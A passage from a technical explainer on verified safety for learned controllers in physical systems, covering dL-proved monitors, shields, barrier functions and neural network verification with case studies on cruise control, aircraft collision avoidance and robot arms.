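The proof is by induction over decisions and reuses the loop invariant J from the original safety proof. At the start, the machine satisfies init, which implies J, and the plant monitor passes. Now suppose the state sᵢ before decision i satisfies J and the plant monitor has passed. The learner can then choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts, so ctrl can lead from sᵢ to uᵢ(sᵢ) for any action uᵢ it picks. Because the environment is accurately modelled, plant can lead from there to the next state, sᵢ₊₁. These two steps form one round of the loop, which preserves J, so sᵢ₊₁ satisfies J and is safe. The motion also fits the model, so the plant monitor passes again and the argument applies to the next decision.

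Monitors can raise false alarms. A false alarm from the controller monitor only removes a harmless action from the list, but one from the plant monitor would lift all restrictions on the learner even though the physics was behaving as expected. JSC therefore needs a plant monitor that passes whenever the motion fits the model. VeriPhy's sandbox is less sensitive to false alarms from the plant monitor, because a failed check ends its loop instead of giving the learner more freedom.

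### Why the learner does not matter

The induction uses only one fact about the learner, that `choose` returns an action from the set it was given. It doesn't use `update`, so this theorem, like the one about the envelope, holds for any learner, even if a programmer gets the sign of the reward wrong and rewards the robot for hitting walls. It also holds from the first decision, before the learner has learned anything. For the same reason, it doesn't guarantee that the learner will ever perform well.

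Reinforcement learning theory usually describes the environment as a Markov decision process, in which each possible next state has a fixed probability. The induction uses no probabilities and depends only on which transitions the model allows. If the 5 per cent disturbance mentioned earlier could occur in every cycle, at ten cycles a second, the chance of avoiding it for ten seconds would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

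Learning is another reason to leave probabilities out. The probability of a crash depends on how often the learner picks each action, and this changes with every update. An update may therefore make an earlier estimate wrong, but it doesn't change the set of permitted actions.

The drawback is that a rare outcome restricts the machine as much as a common one. The car in the earlier example needs about 4.5 metres of extra room to allow for a disturbance of 1 metre per second squared, even if it meets one only once a year. But a disturbance above the modelled bound counts as impossible, however often it occurs.

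### What the theorem needs

Accurate physics is the most demanding condition, because the model must be accurate for every permitted action in every state. If the model contains exact equations of motion, a deviation of one millimetre violates the condition, so designers who expect deviations have to include them in the model as disturbances. The machine must also start in a state that satisfies init, because the induction starts from those states.

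The learner must also always have a safe action to choose. The pseudocode assumes this. In the mathematical version, the learning process ends when the list is empty, which hides the danger just as the robot model without a stop branch did. Engineers have to prove separately that the invariant always leaves at least one action available. VeriPhy's condition on the fallback and CESAR's rule against empty choices both serve this purpose.

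JSC also assumes that the learner observes the entire state directly. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adapts the approach to learning from camera images.

### Keeping the filter after training

A filter can restrict a learner during training, after deployment, or both. Training on a real machine requires a filter because trial and error includes unsafe actions. Crashes in a simulator do no physical damage, so developers can train there without a filter and add one later.

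A policy trained inside the sandbox has a clean safety record because the monitors reject dangerous actions. The learner never tries the rejected actions, so it learns nothing about them, including that they are dangerous.

Q-learning, a standard method, shows what can go wrong. It keeps a table that estimates, for each state and action, the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. Once trained, it picks the action with the highest entry. Suppose every entry in the corridor robot's table starts at zero, and the robot loses one point for each cycle it spends on its errand. At 4.6 centimetres from the wall, the filter has only let it stop, so the entry for stopping has fallen below zero, while the entry for driving at full speed is still zero. This is harmless until the filter is removed, when the robot picks the higher entry and drives into the wall.

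Platzer's reason for keeping the monitors is that learning algorithms are hard to implement correctly. Perfect code would remove that reason but leave the untouched entries. Fulton and Platzer extend their theorem to policies extracted after training, but only if the developers provide a fallback policy known to be safe.

Adding the filter only at deployment keeps the machine safe, but each override may take the policy into situations that its training never covered, where it may be unable to finish its task.

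### The cruise control experiment

Fulton and Platzer tested JSC on adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another without hitting it. Their model uses the distance r between the cars and the rate w at which it grows, so w is negative when the follower is catching up. Braking raises w at the rate A, and accelerating lowers it at the rate B. If w is zero, the follower may also keep it there. The requirement is r ≥ 0, and the starting condition is

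r ≥ w²/(2A)

This is the braking-distance condition from the car example, restated in relative terms, and it again serves as the loop invariant. Before the follower accelerates, the guard checks that the inequality will still hold at the end of the cycle. Braking is always permitted, so the learner always has at least one action to choose from.

Fulton and Platzer compared Q-learning with monitors to the same algorithm without them, both on a grid of discrete states. After training, they ran each policy from all 12,848 starting states where full braking would avoid a crash.

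| Training steps | Method | Crashes | Loses the leader | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Q-learning | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 1,000 | JSC | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 10,000 | Q-learning | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 10,000 | JSC | 0 | 12,538 | 310 |
| 100,000 | Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| 100,000 | JSC | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |

The simulator matched the model, so the theorem already implied that there would be zero crashes, and the result mainly confirms that the implementation works. The other columns show that the learner mostly braked too much when choosing among the permitted actions. According to the paper's text, JSC led to significantly fewer cases of falling behind the leader, but the paper's own figures show more than five times as many. With the monitors, nearly all the crashes were replaced by cases of falling behind.

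The results do favour JSC on learning speed. After 1,000 steps, it followed steadily from 289 states, four times as many as plain Q-learning did after 100,000. Fulton and Platzer conclude that JSC learns more efficiently, but call their experiments preliminary. That caution is appropriate, because even the best policy followed steadily from only 3.7 per cent of the states. Plain Q-learning still crashed from 82 per cent of them after its longest training, so we can infer little from the comparison about learners that drive well. Fulton and Platzer also counted outcomes rather than reward, so their experiments don't show whether the filter reduces a competent learner's reward.

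### Other ways to override a learner

Engineers also build safety filters without dL. Simplex, the oldest design discussed here, needs a rule for when to switch to its reliable backup controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) uses a known model of the physics to decide when to switch. Before each step, the program predicts what will happen if the learned policy acts for one more cycle and the backup then takes over. The learned action goes ahead only if the predicted path is safe and ends in a region where the backup can keep the machine safe indefinitely.

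*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with two related ones and identifies a common source of excessive caution. The filters often judge an action by whether the backup could keep the machine safe afterwards, even when carrying on would be safe. Suppose a car approaches a railway crossing with a backup that brakes. Close to the tracks, driving for one more cycle and then braking would leave the car standing on them, so model predictive shielding rejects driving on and the car never crosses. A newer method called gatekeeper also considers driving normally for several seconds before braking, which shows that the car can get across. The paper proves that gatekeeper lets the learned policy act in every state where model predictive shielding does. But gatekeeper must predict the policy's behaviour over those seconds, while a controller monitor needs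 only the next action.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, start from rules in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the pump never runs while the valve is closed". An algorithm turns the rules into a shield, which can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, as in JSC, or correct the learner's unsafe choices, as in VeriPhy. The rules then hold no matter how slowly the learner improves.

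Such shields work on discrete states. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer object that these shields cannot express continuous motion, though they grant that temporal logic states many constraints on discrete planning concisely. To use a shield on the corridor robot, designers would have to divide the distance into cells and show that each action permitted in a cell is safe from every point in that cell.

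Control barrier functions handle continuous motion directly. The filter picks the action closest to the learner's proposal that satisfies

h′ ≥ −α(h)

where h is the barrier function, h′ is its rate of change, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. For the corridor robot, we can take h = d and α(h) = γh. Since d changes at the rate −v, the condition becomes v ≤ γd. With γ equal to 1 per second, a robot that proposes 25 centimetres per second gets 20 when it is 20 centimetres from the wall, and 4 when it is 4 centimetres away. It slows down gradually, whereas the original guard allows full speed until 5.5 centimetres and then nothing.

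Because the robot decides only every ε seconds, γ must not exceed 1/ε. At exactly 1/ε, the condition becomes d ≥ εv, which is the guard of the most permissive safe envelope from the earlier comparison. A computer can solve for the closest safe action in real time. According to Kim and colleagues, the main difficulty is constructing a valid h for a machine with limited actuators. For the car, distance alone is not enough.

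Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes a suitable function instead of asking engineers to find one. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) defines the value of a state x as

V(x) = sup over controls of (inf over times of ℓ)

Here ℓ measures how far the machine is from danger, so V is the largest margin that any control can maintain throughout a given period. Where V is positive, the machine can avoid danger for that long. The calculation resembles CESAR's game, but instead of a formula it produces a table with one number for each point on a grid of states. With 100 points for each quantity, a machine described by four quantities needs 100 million entries, and one described by six needs a trillion.

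Once the table exists, a filter that uses it needs as little computation as one that uses a barrier function, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes. For robots that act on camera images, the table is impractical to compute, so researchers train a network to approximate V, and the guarantee then depends on how accurate the approximation is. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) shows a filter of this kind that keeps a robot from spilling a bag's contents but also stops it from lifting the bag.

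| Method | Model needed | Guarantee if the model is right | Main limit on scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSC | hybrid program | safe without a time limit, by a machine-checked proof | finding invariants, solving arithmetic |
| Simplex with model predictive shielding | known physics and a backup controller | the backup can always take over safely | finding a backup that works from enough states |
| Temporal-logic shield | finite abstraction of the machine | the stated rules always hold | number of discrete states |
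| Control barrier function | differential equations and a valid h | the machine stays where h ≥ 0 | constructing h |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | differential equations | safe for the computed period, apart from grid error | number of quantities in the state |

All five methods can treat the learned policy as a black box, so the size of its network is no obstacle.

### Filters on large robot models

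Since 2025, researchers have put such filters on vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The experiments described here used control barrier functions, so their guarantees do not come from dL proofs.

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built AEGIS, a filter for robot arms. A vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way, and an object detector and depth cameras locate it. AEGIS encloses this obstacle and the robot's hand in separate ellipsoids, and changes each movement just enough to keep them apart. Hu and colleagues prove that the hand will not touch the obstacle, provided that AEGIS identifies the hazard correctly and each ellipsoid completely encloses its object. The second condition may fail because AEGIS discards the farthest 20 per cent of the measured points as outliers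 before it fits the obstacle's ellipsoid. The proof also does not cover the rest of the arm or any other obstacle.

They created a simulated benchmark, SafeLIBERO, with 1,600 episodes. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) gives results for the benchmark's individual scenarios. Averaged over the eight scenarios in the "Object" group, AEGIS raised the share of episodes in which the model π0.5 avoided collisions from 23 to 75 per cent, and raised task success from 54 to 80 per cent. Although AEGIS has a proof of collision avoidance, collisions still occurred in a quarter of these episodes. In the worst scenario, the model with AEGIS avoided collisions in only 32 per cent of episodes.

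In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) used a similar filter on a real robot arm that had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer. In every run, an obstacle blocked the direct path. They tested π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, with 20 runs for each combination of task, model and training data. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot completed its task.

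| Task and model | No filter | Filter | Filter, and training on detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% | 90% |

Every run without the filter included a collision, and no run with it did. Huang and colleagues also tried a further set of demonstrations, bringing the total to 240 filtered runs without a collision. If we treat these runs as independent samples, the true collision rate under these conditions was below about 1.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But the filter alone reduced task success in three of the four cases, and π0.5 completed almost none of its tasks.

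Part of the reason may be the rule of choosing the closest safe action. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes how an arm can get stuck when an obstacle blocks its path, because the model keeps outputting actions that go straight ahead and the filter keeps holding the arm at the obstacle's edge. The proposed remedy keeps the safety constraint and adds a preference for actions that lead around the obstacle.

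Huang and colleagues changed the training data instead. When an override moves the arm off the direct path, a model trained only on direct movements has no examples to follow. They therefore replaced most of the direct demonstrations with ones that pass above, to the left or to the right of an obstacle, keeping the total number the same. Success rose to between 75 and 90 per cent. Training on varied paths with no obstacle gave success rates of 65 to 75 per cent, so the model does not need training in avoiding the particular hazard.

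π0.5 still needed the filter after the better training. When Huang and colleagues switched the filter off for the sponge task, π0.5 avoided collisions in 65 per cent of runs after training on detours around obstacles, and in 80 per cent after training on the other varied paths. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 35 and 50 per cent.

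## Can a neural network be proved safe, so that no runtime check is needed?

A filter can keep a robot arm from hitting an obstacle and still leave it unable to finish its task. If the network never proposed an unsafe action, the filter would have nothing to override. After training, the network's weights are fixed and its output depends only on its input, so engineers can check before deployment whether any input leads to an action that the controller monitor would reject. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) develops this idea into a method called VerSAILLE. It uses the same proved envelope and monitor as the sandbox, but checks the network against the monitor for all relevant states in advance.

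### A question about one decision

Suppose a tiny network controls the corridor robot and computes its speed from the distance as

f(d) = 25 − max(0, 25 − 4d)

The function max(0, z) is called a ReLU, and most networks in this field consist of weighted sums and ReLUs. This one has a single ReLU. It makes the robot drive at 4d within 6.25 centimetres of the wall and at 25 centimetres per second everywhere else. Under the most permissive safe envelope, we have to show that

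d ≥ 0 → 0 ≤ f(d) ≤ 25 ∧ d ≥ 0.22 f(d)

Near the wall, the robot covers 0.88d in one cycle, which is never more than d. Farther away, it covers 5.5 centimetres and has at least 6.25 centimetres of room. The formula therefore holds at every distance, so a monitor would never reject this network's speed. If training had produced a speed of 5d instead of 4d, the formula would be false. At 4 centimetres from the wall, the network would choose 20 centimetres per second, and the robot would need 4.4 centimetres but have only 4.

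For a network g and an envelope with loop invariant J, the general condition is

J(x) → ctrlMon(x, g(x)) for every state x

If it holds, Teuber and colleagues prove that the safety theorem carries over from the envelope to the network:

precondition → [(g; plant)∗] safe

A hybrid program can represent the network in a dL formula. The program assigns arbitrary values to the outputs, then tests that these are the values the network computes. It is called the network's mirror, and it exists for networks built from ReLUs and most other common activation functions, including the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent.

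The proof is the same induction over rounds as for JSC, except that the advance check, rather than a filter, ensures that every action passes the monitor. Because the KeYmaera X proof already covers the motion, the network analysis involves no differential equations and covers only a single decision, so the result has no time limit.

### The cruise-control query

The main example in the paper is a car that follows another car travelling at constant speed. As in the earlier cruise-control experiment, let r be the distance between the cars and w the rate at which it grows. The network reads r and w and picks the rate a at which w changes, from −B for full acceleration to B for full braking. The invariant is r > 0 and r ≥ w²/(2B). Apart from full braking, which the envelope always allows, an action must meet this condition, where T is the longest time between decisions:

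r + wT + aT²/2 > (w + aT)²/(2B)

The left side is the distance at the end of the cycle, and the right side is the distance the car then needs to brake. A further condition rules out motions in which the gap closes and reopens within one cycle, because a check at the end of the cycle would miss the collision.

Teuber and colleagues set T to 0.1 and B to 100. Suppose the follower is 5 units behind and closing at 25. It needs 3.125 units to brake, so the state satisfies the invariant. If it coasts for one cycle, only 2.5 units remain and a collision is unavoidable. The inequality requires a to be at least about 21.6, so the network has to brake with more than a fifth of its full force. One of the networks in the study made a wrong decision near this state, and the simulated car crashed. If the units are metres and seconds, these cars brake at ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the example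 is a benchmark rather than a realistic model of a car.

Networks are rarely reliable outside the range of values they were trained on, so the query also limits r to between 0 and 100 and w to between −200 and 200. To justify these limits, the model includes a test that discards every run that leaves the range. As with other tests, the discarded runs can include real collisions. For example, the theorem doesn't cover a follower that falls 120 behind. The network might bring it back into range at a closing speed of 150, when it would need a distance of 112.5 to stop and have only 100. So the car still needs a runtime check that it is within the range, even if the network has passed the proof.

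### Turning one hard query into many easy ones

Existing programs that verify neural networks accept only linear constraints in a fixed format, such as "if the inputs lie in this box, no output lies in any of these regions". The cruise-control query contains squares of the speed and products of acceleration and distance, and it combines its conditions with nested "and"s and "or"s. Solvers for general real arithmetic accept such formulas, but when Teuber and colleagues tried six of them on two versions of a network with 256 ReLUs, none found an answer, and three were still running after 12 hours.

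Their own procedure, Mosaic, works in four steps.

1. It adds straight-line bounds to each curved constraint. For speeds from 0 to 100 and B = 100, for instance, r ≥ w²/(2B) certainly holds if r is at least 50, or if r is at least 12.5 and the speed is at most 50. The exact constraint stays in the formula beside its approximations.
2. It divides the inputs into tiles that do not overlap, so that each tile has one query in the standard format.
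3. It passes each query to an existing network verifier, nnenum, which lists the regions of inputs that might violate the linear constraints. Within each region, every ReLU is either on or off throughout, so the whole network reduces to one linear function.
4. It substitutes that linear function into the exact constraints and asks an arithmetic solver whether a real violation exists. This removes false alarms caused by the straight-line bounds.

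The final solver handles only a few input variables, however many neurons the network has. The tiling keeps nnenum from analysing the same inputs repeatedly. For one of the aircraft networks described below, simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, whereas Mosaic needed about 19,000. Teuber and colleagues prove that, for networks made of linear pieces, Mosaic reports a violation within the chosen range exactly when there is one. The worst-case running time is still exponential in the number of ReLUs.

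### Cruise control and the airship

Their program, N³V, analysed the cruise-control networks in 47 to 300 seconds on a laptop processor, depending on the network and the accuracy of the bounds. The larger network, with four layers of 64 ReLUs, output unsafe actions for about 3 per cent of its inputs. Because N³V lists every unsafe region, Teuber and colleagues could start about 13 per cent of further training runs inside those regions. After two rounds of retraining, N³V certified the network everywhere except when the cars were within 0.08 of each other and nearly at the same speed. Teuber and colleagues suggest an emergency-braking backup for those cases.

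They also tried four tools that follow the network and the car together through time, on 0.009 per cent of the states. Only NNV reached a result, taking 711 seconds to show that the car was safe for 0.1 seconds. N³V took 124 seconds to certify the retrained network as safe for unlimited time, except in a small region near contact. The comparison favours N³V because it starts from a finished dL proof, whereas the other tools have to analyse the motion themselves. But the other tools probably could not have reached the same result with more time. When Teuber and colleagues used NNV to check that the car never leaves the invariant, they had to omit states near its edge, where most of the bad decisions were. With one setting, NNV then also "verified" part of the original, unsafe network.

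In another case study, a network steered an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it flew 30,000 evaluation steps without a crash. N³V nevertheless found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The gusts in training and evaluation were uniformly random, and dangerous sequences of them almost never occurred.

### The collision-avoidance networks

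The advice tables of ACAS X, the collision warning system for aircraft, are so large that researchers have trained neural networks to replace them. The networks for vertical manoeuvres have six layers of 45 ReLUs. Each previous advisory has its own network, which outputs one of nine new advisories, from "strengthen descent" to "clear of conflict". Teuber and colleagues checked these networks against an envelope that earlier work had proved safe in dL. Violating the envelope can lead to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

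The analysis covered every case in which the other aircraft flies level, the height difference is at most 8,000 feet, the pilot's aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 100 feet per second, and 6 to 40 seconds remain. It excluded "clear of conflict" advisories.

| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none |
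| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

The times for the unsafe networks are how long N³V took to list every region. It found the first counterexample in each network after 2 minutes to 1.4 hours. In one case, a pilot told to climb is then ordered to descend, and a near-collision follows six seconds later.

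The two positive results do not hold when the other aircraft is also climbing or descending. A partial search of those cases found counterexamples for both "safe" networks. The system also switches networks whenever the advisory changes, so it soon moves from a safe network to an unsafe one, which makes the set of networks unsafe as a whole.

With 270 ReLUs, these were the largest networks the team had verified. The paper reports that related work with unlimited-time guarantees handled networks of no more than 30 neurons. The vision-language-action models that control robot arms are many orders of magnitude larger. The query also needs a formula that relates the network's inputs to safe actions, and nobody has such a formula for camera images.

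### Two highway networks, both refuted

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied the method to a case study set for the ABZ 2025 conference. A network drives a car on a highway and chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. In their dL model, the car shares a single lane with another car whose speed can change at any time. The leading car may brake as hard as B, but the following car can count only on a weaker braking power b. If v is the follower's speed, u the leader's, and "gap" the free road between them, the follower can stay safe by braking only if

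gap + u²/(2B) > v²/(2b)

For example, suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the leader can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the follower can only count on 4. If both brake, the leader stops in 90 metres and the follower in 112.5, so the gap must exceed 22.5 metres. The follower needs another 30 metres if it may hold its speed for up to a second before its next decision. Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that a car following such rules never collides with the other car, whether it drives behind or ahead, but they checked the networks only for driving behind.

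The networks supplied with the case study did not fit its written specification, because their "brake" action lowered a target speed instead of applying the brakes. When the car was travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "braking" set the target to 15, so the car sped up. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained a new network that controlled acceleration directly, using the same simulator and otherwise its default settings.

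N³V found 14,917 counterexample regions in this network in 3.6 hours. The team searched for actual crashes from one sample state in each region and found 538 with the simulator's usual traffic, all avoidable by braking, and 3,593 when the leading car made an emergency stop. Every run began where the verifier had already found a bad decision, so these counts are not crash rates. But the network also crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs from ordinary safe starting states when the leading car braked hard and its own car's brakes had only their guaranteed power.

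The simulator explains much of this. Its other cars follow a driver model designed for studying congestion, which rarely makes them brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn about emergency stops. The network also always had full braking power in training.

In a second attempt, Prebet and colleagues made the leading cars start an emergency stop with 15 per cent probability in each control round, and began 80 per cent of training runs in states that satisfied the invariant. They shrank the network to two layers of 16 neurons and gave the car a fixed braking power of 5 metres per second squared. The new network never crashed in 1,000 test runs behind a braking car. From those runs alone, we could be 95 per cent confident that its crash rate under the test conditions was below about 0.3 per cent. But N³V still found 11,059 counterexample regions, and simulations started in them produced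 4,852 crashes in usual traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car.

A few of these crashes, 181 and 40 respectively, occurred even when the car braked as hard as it could from the start, which the dL proof rules out. They were caused by the simulator, which moves the cars in small time steps. If a program computes each step from the speed at the start of that step, a car that brakes from 20 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared takes 41 metres to stop at ten steps per second and 40.1 metres at a hundred, while the exact distance is 40 metres. With finer steps, the crashes under full braking disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

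Neither network was safe enough to drive without a runtime check. Prebet and colleagues ran the first network with a monitor and fallback, as in VeriPhy's sandbox, and separately with a shield that lets the network choose among the safe actions, as in JSC. Behind a braking car, neither version crashed in 1,000 runs, and the average reward rose from 5.44 to 16.47. The monitor was a Python program without VeriPhy's compilation proof. Prebet and colleagues also had to relax the shield's check on the physics, because the simulator deviated from the model so often that the shield would otherwise have been inactive in most states.

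### Rounding

All these proofs treat a network's weights and outputs as real numbers. Small onboard processors often compute in fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps only a set number of binary digits after the point. *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* points out that safety checks of neural controllers generally ignore the errors this introduces. These errors can build up from one layer to the next, and even a tiny error in the output can matter.

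For example, suppose the corridor robot has stopped 5 centimetres from the wall, but an error changes its speed command from zero to 0.1 centimetres per second. It touches the wall fifty seconds later. Stopping earlier only postpones the collision, because the robot can never back away. The original envelope is safe in exact arithmetic, but no controller inside it can be safe once such errors are possible. Allowing the robot to reverse solves the problem.

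Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, describe this as a game. Demon picks the control actions, and Angel adds errors of limited size to the sensor readings, the computed command, or both. An envelope is robust if Demon can always keep the machine safe:

precondition → [(input error; ctrlᵈ; output error; plant)∗] safe

The raised d means that Demon makes the choices in ctrl. To avoid solving the game directly, the paper gives a condition in real arithmetic that guarantees robustness. A robust envelope only ensures that some action is safe in each state, so the network has to pass a stricter test:

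J(x₀) ∧ x₁ is x₀ with an input error ∧ x₂ is g(x₁) with an output error → ctrlMon(x₀, x₂)

The monitor compares the true state x₀ with the command actually executed, x₂. N³V can check this condition much as before. A program called Daisy then generates fixed-point code for the network and bounds the code's rounding error, which must not exceed the error allowed in the proof.

In the paper's robot example, a simple formula stands in for the network. It sets the speed to 9.5 − 100/(d + 10), where d is the distance from the wall and ranges from 0 to 100. The robot makes a decision every second, and the distance and speed can each be off by up to 0.25. At the wall, the exact formula gives −0.5, so the robot backs away. If the sensor reads 0.25 instead of 0 and the motor adds another 0.25, the speed is still negative, at about −0.006. Because this much error is harmless, the program can also use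 fewer bits and run faster. A 32-bit version takes 68 processor cycles, while one with at most 17 bits stays within the error bound and takes 30.

The method exposed a weakness in the cruise-control envelope from 2024. At the edge of the invariant, that envelope relies on the car braking at exactly full force, and any shortfall leads to a crash. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert had to revise the envelope and prove it safe again before they could verify the network with rounding taken into account.

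| Network | Check in exact arithmetic | Check with errors | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h |
| Cruise control, three actions | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h |
| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h |

All four networks passed. Three of them choose from a list of actions, and rounding can change which one they choose near a decision boundary. The proof still holds as long as every action that could result is safe. The aircraft networks needed 42-bit arithmetic when all numbers had the same length. Adjusting the length of each number separately saved only 2 to 6 per cent of the bits and hardly changed the speed.

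The resulting chain is weaker than VeriPhy's in one respect, because KeYmaera X checks the proof of the envelope but not N³V's result. The theorem applies only if that result is correct. N³V's algorithm has been proved correct on paper, but its implementation, the solvers it calls, the code generator and the hardware compiler all have to be trusted.

### Proof in advance or a filter at runtime

A proof about a network applies to one set of weights. After retraining, engineers can reuse the envelope, its proof and the monitor, but they have to run the network check again, and it may show that the new network is unsafe. The check takes minutes for cruise control and took up to several hours for the aircraft and highway networks. A network that keeps learning while it drives changes its weights too often for repeated checks to be practical. The JSC theorem covers such a learner, so Platzer's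 claim of strong guarantees "even in the presence of learning" depends on the filter.

A filter takes little computation, but its overrides can hurt performance, as they did when robot arms failed at their tasks. Prebet and colleagues recommend advance verification for machines that have no obvious fallback. A verified network also behaves in service exactly as its developers trained it to, because no filter changes its commands. However, a monitor checks the command that the computer actually produced, so it catches faults in the software that runs the network, which a proof about the network's weights does not cover.

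Neither approach removes the need for a plant monitor, since the network proof also takes the differential equations as given.

The two approaches also work well together because they use the same monitor formula. Engineers can verify a network, retrain it on the counterexamples, and keep the filter for any unsafe regions that remain. In the cruise-control study, only a small region near contact remained, so a filter would almost never have to intervene. The highway networks had thousands of unsafe regions, so safety depended mostly on the filter.

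## What remains of the guarantee when the physical model is wrong?

The plant monitor can detect when the machine or its surroundings move in a way the equations rule out, but from then on none of the safety theorems applies.

Suppose the corridor robot is 6 centimetres from a box, and someone starts pushing the box towards it at 10 centimetres per second. The controller monitor accepts full speed, because the guard requires only 5.5 centimetres. The robot and the box now approach each other at 35 centimetres per second. If the next reading comes after 0.1 seconds, they are 2.5 centimetres apart, and the plant monitor's check fails because it requires at least 3 centimetres. Even if the robot stops at once, the box reaches it a quarter of a second later. The robot could avoid the collision by backing away fast enough, but its model doesn't include reversing, so no proof covers that move.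 If the next reading comes only after the full 0.22 seconds, the robot and the box have already collided.

At this point, VeriPhy's sandbox hands over to unverified code, and JSC lets the learner try any action.

### Rewarding a return to the model

A refined version of JSC uses rewards to steer the learner back towards the modelled behaviour. Instead of true or false, its graded monitor returns a number that measures how far the observed motion is from the predicted motion. For example, if the model predicts a distance of 3.5 centimetres and the sensor reads 2.5, the error is 1 centimetre. While the plant monitor's check fails, the learner earns more reward for a smaller error.

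Fulton and Platzer report that in experiments this quickly returned the learner to states known to be safe. Platzer calls the result a "graceful recovery", but adds that how to prove safety in such cases, rather than just observe a recovery, is still an open question.

Whether the reward helps probably depends on how the model is wrong. Suppose the wheels drive the robot 20 per cent faster than commanded. Over 0.1 seconds, the error is 5 millimetres at full speed but only 1 millimetre at 5 centimetres per second, so the learner gets more reward for slowing down, which is also safer. With the moving box, the error is 1 centimetre at any speed, so the learner gets the same reward whether it drives on or stops. The learner also has to find out by trial and error which actions are rewarded, while nobody knows which actions are safe.

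### Acting safely under several models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) presents model update learning for cases where engineers are confident that one of several models is right but may not know which. The algorithm starts with a finite set of models, each proved safe and each with its own controller monitor and plant monitor. Before every decision, it removes the models whose plant monitors failed on the latest motion. The learner may then choose only actions that pass the controller monitors of all the remaining models.

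The car from the earlier example is travelling at 10 metres per second. It can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and its controller makes a decision every half second. The road may be dry or icy. The car can brake at 5 metres per second squared on a dry road and at 2 on an icy one.

| | Dry road | Icy road |
|---|---|---|
| Room needed to accelerate | 17.35 m | 35.5 m |
| Room needed to brake at once | 10 m | 25 m |
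| Speed after half a second of braking | 7.5 m/s | 9 m/s |

With 30 metres of room, the car may accelerate under the dry model but not under the icy one, so it has to brake. If its speed half a second later is 7.5 metres per second, that rules out the icy model. The car then has about 25.6 metres left and needs only 11.2 metres to accelerate again. If its speed is instead 9 metres per second, that rules out the dry model. The car then has about 25.3 metres left and would need almost 30 metres to accelerate, so it keeps braking.

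Fulton and Platzer prove that the machine never enters an unsafe state if the initial set of models includes an accurate one. The accurate model's plant monitor never fails, so the algorithm never removes that model, and every action the learner takes has passed that model's controller monitor. The rest of the argument is the same as for JSC. The guarantee doesn't depend on identifying which model is accurate.

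The theorem also requires that some action is always safe under every remaining model. With 20 metres of room, the car could easily stop on a dry road, but neither braking nor accelerating is allowed under the icy model, so no allowed action remains. For the theorem to apply, the car must start with more than 25 metres of room, even if the road turns out to be dry.

The assumption that the set contains an accurate model is easy to violate. Suppose the brakes deliver 3.5 metres per second squared. After half a second, the speed is 8.25 metres per second, which contradicts both models, so the algorithm removes both. The published version then allows every action, because there are no models left to rule any out. The designers could avoid this by replacing the icy model with one in which the brakes deliver at least 2 metres per second squared. That model is accurate for all three braking strengths,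 but because it is also consistent with good brakes, the algorithm would never remove it, and the car would always have to keep the long distances needed on ice, even on a dry road.

### Experiments that tell models apart

A car that only accelerates gathers no evidence about its brakes, because both models predict the same motion. With 60 metres of room, both models permit accelerating and braking, but only braking shows which is right. Fulton and Platzer therefore describe an active version of the algorithm. It uses the models' predictions to find safe actions that would refute a model, and takes such an action with some probability at each decision.

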